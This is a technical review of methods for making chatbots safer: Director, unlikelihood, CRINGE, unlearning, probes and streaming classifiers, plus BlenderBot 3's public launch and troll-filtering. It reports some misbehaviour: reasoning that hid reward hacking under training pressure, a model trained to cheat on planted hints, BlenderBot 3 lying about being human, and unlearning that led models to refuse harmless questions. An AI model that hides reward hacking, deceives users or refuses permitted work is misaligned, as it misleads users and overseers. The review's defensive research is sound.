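Human judges compared the two chatbots' replies to 150 of the toxic comments. They considered 107 of Director's replies safe, compared with 54 of the plain chatbot's. They preferred Director's reply 67 times and the plain chatbot's 17 times, and had no preference 66 times.

| | Safe, by the classifier | Safe, by human judges | 95% range for the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
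| Plain chatbot | 60.7% | 36% | 29–44% |
| Director | 90.3% | 71% | 64–78% |

Director's improvement is too large to be due to chance, but human judges found nearly three times as many unsafe replies from Director as the classifier's rate would suggest. By the judges' count, it eliminated about 55% of the unsafe replies, compared with 75% by the classifier's. Human judges did not assess contradiction. The automatic contradiction scores deserve at least as much caution, because Nie and colleagues' detector had missed many contradictions.

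The main text describes the safety classifier as independent, but according to an appendix, it was the same model used for reranking. Director's classifier head learned from the same labelled data as that model. Both Director and the test could therefore miss kinds of offensive language absent from the data, which may be one reason the human judges were stricter.

This overlap should have favoured reranking most, since it selected replies with the same classifier that graded them. Reranking still scored only 74.6%, presumably because beam search produced no candidate that the classifier classified as safe in about a quarter of the conversations. This is good evidence for intervening before a reply is complete.

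The paper doesn't compare Director with a two-stage model that can send a stock reply. The two-stage versions of BST 2.7B had scored about 98% on similar comments, but they started from a larger and more polite chatbot, so that score can't be fairly compared with Director's 71%. Still, developers who cared only about safety had little reason to stop using stock replies.

Director's main appeal is that it answers the user instead of changing the subject. When one message insulted a man, the plain chatbot insulted him too, while Director objected that he was a nice guy.

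Director did not always disagree with offensive messages. In an example from Adolphs and colleagues, a user wrote something obscene and Director responded, "I don't know why you're getting downvoted. This is the correct answer," then added an obscenity of its own. DialoGPT had used nearly the same Reddit phrase to agree with insults.

The training data may have contributed to such failures. Most of the safety examples were single messages with no conversation before them, so Arora and colleagues used each message twice, once as the user's message and once as the reply. This can teach the classifier head to recognise offensive language, but it provides no examples of a reply that is offensive only because it agrees with an offensive message.

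### Blander replies

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that Director's safe replies can be more generic and less related to the user's message. They suggest such replies might be a good way to respond to abuse. F1 measured on polite conversations would not reflect the change if it happened mainly in hostile ones.

In *Click*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) tested Director on the subtler provocations of the BAD conversations. They sampled 25 replies to each and counted how often a classifier rated at least one as toxic. They measured variety as the number of different two-word sequences relative to the length of the replies.

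| | At least one toxic reply in 25 | Variety | Perplexity, by a larger BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic replies only | 45.0% | 0.40 | 5.2 |
| Director | 16.4% | 0.26 | 7.9 |
| Click, their own method | 8.4% | 0.49 | 6.5 |

Director was much safer than fine-tuning alone, but its replies were about a third less varied. Their higher perplexity means that a larger chatbot assigned them lower probability, which suggests they were less natural. Click, which trains the chatbot to make its own bad replies less probable than its good ones, did better on all three measures. Click's developers chose the settings for every method, which may have given Click a small advantage, but Director's developers had also noticed the loss of variety.

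A high γ can produce this effect even when no token is offensive. Suppose a bland word has a classifier estimate of 0.95, and a more specific word has 0.80 because it sometimes appears in arguments. Both are probably harmless, but at γ = 5 the specific word's odds relative to the bland one fall by 58%. Over a whole reply, such shifts favour safe generalities. Arora and colleagues found that F1 fell steadily as they increased γ during generation.

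Bland replies can also hide contradictions. In one example, a user asked Director when it had last cooked an omelette with bacon, and it replied, "Yes, it was delicious!" The reply contradicts nothing but doesn't answer the question.

Anyone who runs Director can set γ to 0, which leaves only the language-model head. In the safety experiments, that head was trained on Reddit data, including abusive content. The built-in classifier therefore uses less computation than a separate safety classifier but is no harder to disable.

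### Learning from users' ratings

Director can also be trained on labels that aren't about safety. Later in 2022, Xu, Ung and colleagues trained it on crowdworkers' ratings of whether a chatbot's replies were satisfactory (*Learning New Skills after Deployment*). They used BlenderBot 2, a 3-billion-parameter chatbot that can search the internet. The workers also suggested better replies and corrected the chatbot's search queries and its choice of search results.

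| Training added to BlenderBot 2 | Replies rated good |
|---|---|
| None | 33.2% |
| Reranking, using the ratings | 36.1% |
| Director, using the ratings | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on suggested replies | 40.3% |
| Fine-tuning on all the corrections | 42.0% |
| Director, using the ratings and corrections | 47.0% |

Good examples helped more than ratings alone, but the ratings still added five points when combined with the corrections. On another chatbot, SeeKeR, they added 2.4 points. This is better evidence for the value of bad examples than most earlier experiments provide, because it compares training on good examples with and without bad ones. However, some of the ratings marked replies as good, so the gain does not come from bad examples alone.

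### Classifiers that follow a reply as it appears

Some later systems also influence token choice. *Root Defence Strategies* (2024) describes a small add-on that predicts the internal state a language model would reach after each candidate token. A classifier then scores that state for harm. Like FUDGE, the method takes each candidate's effect into account, but it avoids running the whole model for every candidate.

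Other systems, such as Anthropic's classifiers, don't change the probabilities but score each token after the model writes it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such system from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its streaming version is a separate model, with up to 8 billion parameters, that labels each new token safe, controversial or unsafe. It flags a reply only after two suspect tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms.

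Director's training labelled every token of a bad reply as bad, but a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences. The Qwen team tried to find where each reply became unsafe. Several language models continued each reply from every point in it, and a point became a candidate if at least 85% of the resulting replies were unsafe or controversial. Models sometimes write harmful continuations of harmless text, so another model then had to confirm that the text up to that point was already unsafe. These labels therefore describe what a text already contains, unlike FUDGE's classifier, which predicts how the text will end.

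The streaming version scored about two points lower on average than a version that reads the finished text. People also marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies, and the system's first flag fell in that sentence 86% of the time. Detection was harder when the text included a model's informal reasoning before its answer, and the system then caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens about two thirds of the time.

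Linear probes, such as the one that monitors Claude, work much like Director's classifier head. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the formula for a simple probe, which multiplies the activity at each token by a fixed set of weights and averages the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself needs about 54 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter.

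Probes generally leave the main model unchanged, as the frozen version of Director did, but they work much better than that version's results would suggest. Today's models are far larger, so their internal activity probably contains more information about safety. The frozen head also used only the last layer, and Cunningham and colleagues found that probes got worse when they used fewer layers. A probe also has an easier task, because it classifies existing text instead of estimating the effect of every possible next token.

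*Kelp* (2025), which also uses the model's internal activity, reports that stopping a reply at the first unsafe token reduced harmful replies from 16.5% to 2.0%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 7.74 to 7.66.

However, relying on single tokens can cause false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) explains that one alarming word can trigger a probe in a harmless conversation, and proposes requiring evidence from several parts of the text. This improved the detection rate by 35.55% when the probes were set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges.

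The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes probes for 29 open models. Each probe reads three layers and scores the user's intent, the safety of the reply and the risk that the reply contains invented facts. The probe adds less than 0.5% overhead to running the model.

Ant Group compared ways of training such a probe when only whole replies are labeled, measuring how often a randomly chosen unsafe token scored higher than a safe one. Weighting every token equally, as Director did, gave 92.3%. Giving more weight to tokens the probe already scored as more likely to be unsafe raised this to 94.8%, because the harmless opening of an unsafe reply then counted for less.

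The best streaming version of Qwen3Guard averaged 89.9% across three tests, below Ant Group's probe, but Ant Group had built two of those tests. On the third, the probe and the largest Qwen3Guard tied at 95.5%. Ant Group's tests include more replies that begin safely and turn harmful later, so they may better measure whether a system reacts at the right moment.

*Run One, Get Two* (2026) extends a simple probe by adding small trainable parts to a second pass through some of the model's layers, while reusing most of the computation the model has already done. According to the paper, a classifier trained only on labels for finished replies may classify those accurately but still miss harmful content as it first appears. During training, another model therefore marks where the harmful content begins in each unsafe reply.

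Ant Group has also used its probe's scores to restrict which tokens a model can choose, a return to guided decoding. In a medical version, the system intervenes only in the parts of a reply where the probe detects a risk.

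## Unlikelihood tested directly on toxic replies, 2022 onwards

In November 2022, Adolphs and colleagues tested unlikelihood training on offensive replies, in the same paper that retrained Director. Xu and colleagues had not tried the method in 2020, and Perez and colleagues had only proposed it. Training with the unlikelihood penalty made a chatbot much less toxic. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the penalty itself, and later experiments have given conflicting results on this.

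### Unlikelihood against Director and CRINGE

The experiment reused the Director team's starting model, data, automatic classifiers and two tests, one on replies to toxic comments and the other on contradiction.

The paper's own method, the CRINGE loss, takes each token of a bad reply, samples an alternative from the model's five most probable other tokens, and trains the model to score the alternative higher. The trained model then answers the training messages again, a classifier labels its answers good or bad, and training repeats with the labeled answers added to the training data.

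| | Safe replies | F1 | Replies without contradiction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 59.4% | 0.159 | 79.3% | 0.180 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 0.153 | 87.0% | 0.171 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 0.165 | 92.3% | 0.180 |
| Director | 95.2% | 0.164 | 94.7% | 0.174 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 0.165 | 95.3% | 0.184 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 0.166 | 96.5% | 0.184 |

Unlikelihood training cut unsafe replies from 40.6% to 13.3% without lowering F1. It also cut contradictions from 20.7% to 7.7%. The chatbot wrote these replies itself, whereas the 2019 experiment on contradiction only scored replies that the researchers supplied.

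Still, the unlikelihood model gave more than twice as many unsafe replies as Director or the model trained with one round of CRINGE. Perspective API, a separate toxicity detector, rated 93.8% of the unlikelihood model's replies safe, compared with 97.5% for one round of CRINGE and 100% for Director.

The gap did not appear when Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot 2 on the crowdworkers' ratings from the earlier Director experiment. Unlikelihood reached an F1 of 0.175, as good as the better version of Director and close to CRINGE's 0.178.

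### Why unlikelihood came behind

The paper does not explain the ranking, but it cites an earlier argument that unlikelihood training can make other unwanted tokens more likely when it makes one less likely. CRINGE can have the same problem because it takes its alternative tokens from the model's top predictions, which may include another insult.

The arithmetic suggests a different explanation. If the bad token has probability p and the sampled alternative has probability q, the CRINGE loss for that token is

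loss = log(1 + p/q)

and its push on the bad token's score is p / (p + q). Unlikelihood's push is p. Since p + q cannot exceed 1, CRINGE always pushes at least as hard. The difference is small when the model strongly favours the alternative. When the model is undecided, with p at 0.01 and q at 0.04, CRINGE pushes with a strength of 0.2, twenty times that of unlikelihood.

CRINGE therefore keeps pushing down bad tokens that already have low probability if no other token is much more likely. Raising the weight α would make unlikelihood push harder on low-probability tokens, but it would increase the push on high-probability tokens by the same factor. Adolphs and colleagues tried values of α up to 5 but did not test whether the size of the push explains the result.

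### What repeating the training added

The repeated training raised CRINGE's share of safe replies from 94.5% to 99.9%. If the first round replaces one insult with another, the classifier can flag the new insult and the next round can penalise it. The gain on contradiction was smaller, from 95.3% to 96.5%.

Adolphs and colleagues did not give unlikelihood the same repeated training, so the fair comparison is between 86.7% and 94.5%. A second round might well have improved unlikelihood's result, because the method had worked much better against repetition when it penalised a model's own output.

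The 99.9% figure should be treated with some caution because the classifier that graded the replies had also labelled the extra training examples. Perspective API gave the same figure, so the chatbot probably had not just learned to produce unsafe replies that one classifier misses. But the paper reports no human ratings, and human judges had found far more unsafe replies from Director than its classifier did.

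A safe reply is also not necessarily a good one. The repeatedly trained chatbot answered one obscene message by saying it was sorry the user felt that way, asking about pets and mentioning that it had a cat. Repeating the training left F1 unchanged at 0.178 on the conversations with user ratings and raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8.

### What the penalty adds to good examples

The unlikelihood model learned from both good and bad examples, but Adolphs and colleagues report no model trained only on the good ones. Zheng and colleagues included such a model in their test, which used 25 replies to each provocation from the BAD dataset.

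| | At least one toxic reply in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic replies only | 45.0% | 5.2 |
| Unlikelihood | 45.3% | 6.3 |
| CRINGE | 43.7% | 9.1 |

By this measure the unlikelihood penalty achieved nothing, and CRINGE did little better. Both were far behind Director.

The two papers may not contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues' measure is strict, since a chatbot that was toxic in only 2.4% of its replies would still fail in about 45% of conversations. They also sampled the replies, which produces more of the rare tokens that unlikelihood barely penalizes, whereas Adolphs and colleagues used beam search. Unlikelihood could remove the insults a chatbot is most likely to write but leave many rarer ones that can still appear when replies are sampled.

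It may also matter when the penalty starts. Korbak and colleagues tried unlikelihood throughout pre-training. Control tokens worked better on most measures, but unlikelihood made the models more robust to automated attempts to provoke them.

In *Learn What NOT to Learn*, Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023) used negative examples without penalising particular tokens. They fine-tuned one model on the safe replies in BAD and another on the toxic ones, then froze both. Their method, LOT, trains BlenderBot-small with the loss

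loss = ξ · L − γ · D(chatbot, toxic model) + λ · D(chatbot, safe model)

where L is the ordinary likelihood loss, ξ, γ and λ are weights, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two models' next-token probabilities differ. The loss falls as the chatbot moves away from the toxic model and towards the safe one.

Because D cannot exceed 1, moving away from the toxic model can lower the loss only by a limited amount, whereas minimising log p can lower it indefinitely. The method should also affect harmless words less, because the two pushes on a word such as "you" largely cancel if both frozen models give it the same probability.

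The paper gives the toxicity scores without a unit. Perplexity here measures the fluency of the replies.

| BlenderBot-small | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.130 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuned on all of BAD | 2.825 | 15.7 |
| Fine-tuned on safe replies only | 1.163 | 8.0 |
| LOT, moving away from the toxic model only | 1.270 | 7.7 |
| LOT, moving towards the safe model only | 1.229 | 7.0 |
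| Full LOT | 0.610 | 7.3 |

Moving away from the toxic model worked no better on its own than leaving the toxic replies out of the data. Combining it with the pull towards the safe model, a second source of good examples, halved the toxicity.

Khalatbari and colleagues report that LOT was four to six times as engaging and fluent as the baselines. In direct comparisons, human judges also found it more than three times as safe as BlenderBot fine-tuned on all of BAD, and nearly twice as safe as Defender, a system that masks suspicious words and rewrites the reply. But the judges never compared LOT with the chatbot trained only on safe replies, which had the lowest toxicity of any baseline. That chatbot's perplexity was close to LOT's, so LOT's advantage over it in engagingness could be much smaller.

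### Preference training and unlearning in large assistants

Developers of large assistants often use preference training. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a loss of the same form as AdvGame's, −log σ(β · h), where h again measures the preferred reply's gain over the rejected one.

The CRINGE loss is closely related to DPO, since log(1 + p/q) equals −log σ(log q − log p). It compares two tokens, whereas DPO compares whole replies and measures the change from the original model. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) extended CRINGE to pairs of replies and report that it outperformed DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions. Repeated rounds of training again improved the results.

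Negative preference optimization (NPO), a method from research on unlearning, drops the preferred reply and keeps the penalty on the bad one:

loss = −log σ(−β · log(P / P₀))

Here P is the probability the model currently assigns to the bad reply, and P₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. With β at 1, the gradient on the reply's log-probability falls to 18% of its starting size when P is a tenth of P₀.

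In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) combined this penalty with ordinary training on refusals and on harmless conversations, and called the result Safe Unlearning. They trained on 100 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and tested on 100 different questions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking questions that the model refused.

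| | Hand-written jailbreaks that worked | Model-written jailbreaks that worked | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.8% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 54.3% | 69% | 4.4% |
| DPO, large β | 24.1% | 48% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 0.2% | 14% | 35.6% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 15% | 29.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 7% | 5.2% |

Training the model only to refuse protected it poorly against disguised requests. Methods that made harmful answers much less probable did far better, including DPO with a small β, which allows a larger gap in probability between good and bad replies. Zhang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks vary a great deal but lead to similar harmful answers, so suppressing the answers is more effective than recognising the requests.

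Safe Unlearning also made the Llama model refuse over a quarter of the harmless questions, compared with only 7.2% for a Mistral model. Circuit Breaker, which changes a model's internal activity on harmful answers, avoided most of these refusals on Llama, so safety training doesn't have to make a model overcautious.

The penalty's effect depended quite strongly on context. The probability of opening the answer with "Here" fell from 0.230 to almost nothing after one harmful question, but only from 0.934 to 0.928 after a harmless question about business etiquette. By contrast, He and Glass's much smaller chatbots had lost common words in every context.

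Yet the model was still weak on hate and toxicity. When Zhang and colleagues tried an automated attack on questions from 16 categories of risk, many failures involved discrimination or hate. They suggest that such harms don't depend on a definite piece of knowledge. Suppressing some examples of prejudice does less to prevent others because prejudice can take many forms, whereas instructions for making a weapon share many steps with other instructions.

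*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about lists of bad examples in general. Unlearning listed harmful answers reduced the success rate of harmful requests to nearly 0% on the question sets used to build the list, but jailbreaks still worked substantially more often than they did against the paper's own method. That method makes the model forget everything outside the subjects it is meant to handle, which would defeat the purpose of an open-domain chatbot.

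### Removed or only hidden?

A model may stop giving bad replies and still be able to produce them. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's output cannot establish whether unlearning has removed the influence of the training data. Output can also mislead more directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on a model's written reasoning cut references to reward hacking by 61%, while the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

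*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared GPT-2 before and after DPO and found that its parameters had barely changed, including the sets of weights that promote toxic words. DPO had made the model less toxic through many tiny adjustments, which *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later traced to four groups of neurons.

The most relevant recent test is in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* by Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026). They reduced models' toxicity with several methods, then tried to restore it by fine-tuning on ten toxic examples. They also used an automated search to look for text that, when added before a prompt, would make the detoxified model's internal activity resemble the original model's.

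The paper's own method, REPO, trains a model so that a small classifier cannot tell from the model's internal activity whether it is processing a toxic or a harmless continuation. REPO also keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for GPT-2 Medium, which scored 0.513 before any treatment.

| | After treatment | After ten toxic examples | Under automated attack |
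|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.660 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.347 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.208 |

Ten examples restored about half of the toxicity that DPO and NPO had removed, and 29% of what REPO had removed. Under the automated attack, the DPO model became more toxic than the original model. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples restored almost none of the removed toxicity.

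Ten examples are too few to teach a model much new abuse, so most of the toxicity that returned was probably already in the model. The experiment lacks a useful control, a model that had never learned toxic language and was given the same ten examples. The results also vary between models. On the larger Gemma 2B, the ten examples raised the DPO model's toxicity score only from 0.244 to 0.304, and the attack raised it to 0.269. NPO had barely reduced toxicity on that model, from 0.486 to 0.439.

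The effects of penalties may still be harder to undo than those of training a model to refuse. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) trained models to forget facts about invented authors, then fine-tuned them on sentences with a similar structure. Models treated with DPO or trained to say they didn't know recovered the facts almost fully within a few steps. Those treated with NPO or by minimising log p recovered less. In the toxicity test, DPO and NPO had been about equally easy to undo, so the ranking may depend on what the model is meant to unlearn.

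He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, come closer to providing the missing control, though for cheating instead of toxicity. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 examples to follow planted hints that pointed to wrong answers. After this training, a hint made the model abandon an answer it otherwise got right 70.3% of the time, up from 26.1%.

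Minimising log p on the cheating examples, alongside ordinary training, reduced the cheating rate only to 44.7%. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same method cut the rate to 0.6%, but mainly because the model stopped giving usable answers. It answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly.

Fine-tuning on good answers to hinted questions worked much better, lowering GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 5.9%. When the researchers retrained this model on 2,000 cheating examples, the rate rose to 35.5%, only half the rate that the same number of examples had originally produced. The fine-tuning had therefore made cheating harder to relearn, but not impossible.

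PEARL, a method from He and colleagues, got a more lasting result by training the model to recover from its own bad starts. It begins some training replies with part of a cheating answer, lets the model continue, and rewards it for reaching the right answer. The rate fell to 2.0% and returned to 21.8% after the same retraining. After retraining on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples instead, it rose only to 4.1%, compared with 11.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. But on the Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning resisted retraining on 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did.

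## BlenderBot 3 in public use, 2022

On 5 August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website and invited adults in the United States to talk to it. Most of the earlier safety tests had used paid crowdworkers or fixed sets of messages, but the website's users were people who chose to use it for their own reasons, including journalists.

BlenderBot 3 has 175 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as BST 2.7B. Meta made it by fine-tuning OPT-175B, a language model whose training data included Reddit. It can search the internet and keep notes on what a user has said.

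### Safeguards without negative training

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe the safeguards in the released system. None of them came from negative training.

| Safeguard | Kind | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on SaFeRDialogues | Data | Gave the chatbot examples of recovering gracefully after an unsafe message |
| Safety classifier | Classifier | Checked the user's message and the planned reply |
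| List of keywords | Word list | Checked the same messages for listed terms |
| Checks for self-harm and medical topics | Topic checks | Triggered messages written in advance |
| Feedback buttons | Users | Let people report what got through |

The classifier was trained on toxic Wikipedia comments, the "Build it Break it Fix it" messages and BAD. If the classifier or the word list flagged a message, the system changed the subject. The design was essentially the two-stage model of 2020 with a much larger chatbot. BlenderBot 2 had used baked-in safety, but the team dropped that approach because in the 2020 tests a separate classifier had been safer and about as engaging.

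According to Shuster and colleagues, the released version of BlenderBot 3 did not yet use Director, the chatbot with a built-in classifier. They had trained BlenderBot 3 on crowdworkers' corrections, which are good examples, and left learning from disliked replies for a later version. Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), nevertheless presented Director as part of the company's approach.

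Without the safety checks around it, BlenderBot 3 was safer than the first BlenderBot in three of four test settings. The exception was deliberate provocation with unsafe messages, where at least one of three automatic tools flagged 27.8% of its replies, compared with 16.1% for the first BlenderBot. In a separate test with hateful messages, a safety classifier flagged 42.6% of BlenderBot 3's replies and 6.5% of the older chatbot's.

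### What the press found

Within days, journalists had published offensive and false replies from the chatbot. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) describes screenshots posted by a Wall Street Journal reporter. In one, the chatbot wrote that Jews are "overrepresented among America's super rich", and in others it claimed that Donald Trump was still president. Bloomberg News' *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) covers similar replies.

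In conversations with CNN, BlenderBot 3 claimed to be human and to have a wife. Thorbecke, in *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive*, reports that when caught in a contradiction, it answered, "That was just a lie to make people leave me alone." Its opinions also depended on who was asking. Meyer (2022), in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*, notes that it called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both "a good businessman" and "too creepy and manipulative".

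The safeguards were poorly suited to catching many of these replies. The sentence about Jews contains no swear word or slur, and a false claim about an election isn't toxic in the sense the classifier had learned. The AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested to CNN that the chatbot had picked up the claim about Trump from training data written while Trump was in office.

None of BlenderBot 3's safeguards targeted contradictions. In Shuster and colleagues' own tests, crowdworkers judged 85.8% of its replies consistent, compared with 87.0% for the first BlenderBot, a much smaller model.

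Meta kept the website running. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, wrote on 8 August that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but that public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. Meta had required users to accept that the chatbot could make untrue or offensive statements, and to agree not to provoke such statements on purpose. Unlike Tay, which Microsoft had withdrawn, BlenderBot 3 did not learn from users as it talked to them, so hostile users could draw offensive replies from it without making its replies to others worse.

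### How often users objected

Pineau also reported that Meta had collected 70,000 conversations by 8 August. In feedback covering 260,000 replies, users had flagged 0.11%, or about 290, as inappropriate. The rate in a smaller early test was 0.16%, or about 15 of 9,197 replies.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest count. It covers 227,637 conversations that users agreed to share between the launch and 17 November 2022, containing 2.76 million chatbot replies. Users flagged 0.10% of these replies as inappropriate.

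Users flagged about 0.1% of BlenderBot 3's replies as inappropriate, but the true rate was probably much higher, since only 31% of users ever gave feedback. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample, and the majority found 1.1% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate. At that rate, about 30,000 replies over the whole period would have been inappropriate despite passing the safeguards.

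Xu and colleagues also separated out hostile conversations, defined as those in which the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. They admit that this threshold is fairly arbitrary.

| | Other conversations | Hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Users' messages that crowdworkers found inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot's replies that crowdworkers found inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
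| Chatbot's replies that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |

The chatbot's replies were far more polite than its users' messages. It was four times as likely to give an inappropriate reply in hostile conversations as in others, but users flagged such replies at almost the same rate in both. People who are trying to get an offensive reply have little reason to flag it. A low flag rate is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe, especially in hostile conversations, where safety matters most.

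The flags were also unreliable as evidence that a reply was inappropriate, since crowdworkers considered 45.8% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate to be good.

The setting affected these figures too. Before the press coverage, Meta had attracted a small number of users through advertisements, and they were much less hostile. After the launch, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta itself.

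### Turning feedback into training data

Each reply came with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. A user who chose thumbs-down could give a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have written instead. Meta planned to retrain the model on this material in large batches and release the data to other researchers.

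Before the launch, Xu and colleagues had compared ways of learning from such feedback in their 2022 study with crowdworkers. In one method, reward-based learning, the chatbot writes several replies, a classifier trained on the ratings picks the best one, and the chatbot is then trained on that reply. This raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies to 36.4%, about the same as with reranking and slightly lower than with Director.

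The ratings were more useful on SeeKeR, which was better at using search results. The share of good replies rose from 49.3% to 53.7% with reranking and 55.5% with Director. Fine-tuning on workers' suggested replies reached only 52.2%, although it had done better than Director on BlenderBot 2. So it isn't clear from this study whether a chatbot learns more from disliked replies or from suggested replacements.

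Director's advantage was also smaller in workers' scores for whole conversations, which were out of 5. Training on the ratings alone did not raise the average. With Director, it went from 3.09 to 3.07 on BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 on SeeKeR. It rose only when the researchers added the workers' corrections, reaching 3.38 on BlenderBot 2 and 3.73 on SeeKeR.

These workers were paid to get help with tasks such as finding recipes. They had no reason to abuse the chatbot or lie about its replies.

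### Users who give false feedback

A user who wants to corrupt a chatbot can give a thumbs-up to abuse and a thumbs-down to harmless replies. If developers train on this feedback without filtering it, they teach the chatbot the opposite of what they want. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to find such users, whom they call trolls, and ignore them.

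Most of the experiments used simulated trolls. The researchers took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled safe or unsafe, divided them among imaginary users with about ten messages each, and changed some of the labels. They trained a safety classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on correctly labelled ones. Its error rate was 4% when all the users were honest and 31% when half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

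To detect false labels, Ju and colleagues split the data into parts and trained a classifier on all but one of them. They used it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this for each part. A label that disagrees with the prediction is suspicious, but the classifier also makes mistakes, especially on difficult messages. The user's other labels provide more evidence. One of the methods gives each label the score

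score = α · f + (1 − α) · g

where f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and the classifier gives a label a 60% chance of being right. If the user's other labels average 90%, the score is 0.75. If they average 20%, it is 0.4, and the method might discard the label.

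A simpler method did better overall. It discards everything from users who disagree with the classifier too often, then discards individual suspicious labels from everyone else. The table shows the error rates of the final safety classifier. In every row except the first, half the users are trolls.

| What the trolls do | No protection | Removing suspicious users and labels | Removing every false label |
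|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Reverse most labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Reverse most labels, on difficult messages | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Write only subtle abuse and call it safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

Judging each label without considering who gave it reduced the 31% only to 19%. Discarding all the data from some users, without checking individual labels, reduced it less, to 23%, because even trolls gave some correct labels.

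The method failed in the last row, where none of the others Ju and colleagues tried did better than no protection. They suspect this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. A classifier that cannot recognise such abuse will tend to label it safe when a troll has done so.

The method that discards whole users caught 63% of the false labels in this case without removing any correct ones, but the final error rate still rose to 38%. The paper does not explain why. This kind of attack is realistic, since a patient troll has good reason to avoid obvious insults.

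Ju and colleagues ran a small test on 527 real messages that people sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Considering a user's other messages again helped to identify poor messages. But the test covered what people wrote to the chatbot, not false ratings of its replies.

Real trolls may have been less of a problem than the simulated ones. On the public website, crowdworkers agreed with ratings from hostile conversations nearly as often as with other ratings, so Xu and colleagues think much of the feedback from hostile users was genuine. A classifier trained on 94,428 public ratings was 80.7% accurate, and removing suspicious users raised that only to 82.0%. A classifier trained on a quarter as many labels from paid crowdworkers reached 88.8%. Careless or idiosyncratic ratings, which are harder to filter out than deliberately false ones, may account for much of the gap between public and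 crowdworker labels.

### BlenderBot 3x

In June 2023, Meta published an updated chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. Its developers trained it to avoid bad replies using the CRINGE loss instead of Director. They labeled replies as good or bad with a reward model trained on the public feedback, crowdworkers' labels and older safety data.

Xu and colleagues first compared several versions with 3 billion parameters. The last column of the table gives the share of replies in the most hostile conversations that a safety classifier labeled safe. Each version from the third row on adds something to the version in the second row.

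| Training | Good replies, by the reward model | F1 | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 0.165 | 64.2% |
| CRINGE on good and bad replies | 90.4% | 0.175 | 59.8% |
| Plus a penalty on unsafe replies | 71.3% | 0.123 | 64.8% |
| Plus one stock reply to unsafe messages | 39.7% | 0.138 | 99.4% |
| Plus varied stock replies | 87.7% | 0.156 | 99.4% |
| Plus varied stock replies, penalised in safe conversations | 90.4% | 0.172 | 99.6% |
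| All of the above except the single stock reply | 88.8% | 0.174 | 99.8% |

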